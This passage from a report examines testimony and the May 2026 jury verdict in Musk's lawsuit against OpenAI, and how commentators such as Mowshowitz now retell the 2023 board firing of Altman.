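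Robertson and colleagues mention no question about effective altruism or the pace of AI in their posts on Toner and Murati, but the lawyers may have asked one, since live coverage leaves out much of what a witness says. Molo had little reason to ask, because an ideological motive would have made the former directors less useful to Musk. OpenAI's lawyers had more to gain from the question, but the company had told the public in March 2024 that the firing did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development, and it could not easily argue the opposite in court.

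### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

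The verdict did not resolve the dispute over the firing. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors ruled only on whether Musk had met a three-year deadline, not on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. This required them to consider what Musk knew and when, but not whether Altman had lied to his directors, why four of them had voted against him, or which witnesses to believe. The result is therefore neither a finding that Altman was honest nor a court's endorsement of the memo.

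### How people tell the story now

Sutskever's deposition changed how people who follow AI closely talk about the firing. Daniel Eth, a researcher whose post Mowshowitz quoted, wrote that it "really was overwhelmingly an Ilya & Mira led effort", in which effective altruism played a minor part and somehow became the scapegoat. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the affair now looked like a typical break-up between co-founders, unusual only because the winning side reversed itself so quickly. Another said the stated reason for the firing had turned out to be the real one.

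Mowshowitz agreed that the firing was mostly about lying and management, as he had argued since 2023. He also called blaming effective altruists "a brilliant response" that had buried Altman's misconduct and cleared the board of people who might oppose him. He was treating the coup account as a deliberate tactic by Altman's side. The account did help Altman, but Mowshowitz named no one who had planned it.

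Some of the new retellings still describe a coup but name different conspirators. Mowshowitz reproduced an example of a widely shared kind of summary in which Sutskever plots with Murati for more than a year. Sutskever had rejected the word "planning", and Murati's part in the decision is still unclear, since she supplied evidence against Altman and then wanted him back. Marketing AI Institute listed "a failed plot to merge with Anthropic" among the revelations, although the merger talks were brief and began after the firing.

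Musk's lawsuit also brought attention back to safety. At the trial, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* listed the release of GPT-4 in India among the "red flags" that led to the firing, alongside the complaints about Altman's management. Accelerationists had accused the directors in 2023 of caring too much about safety, but by 2026 some of OpenAI's critics were praising them for a similar concern.
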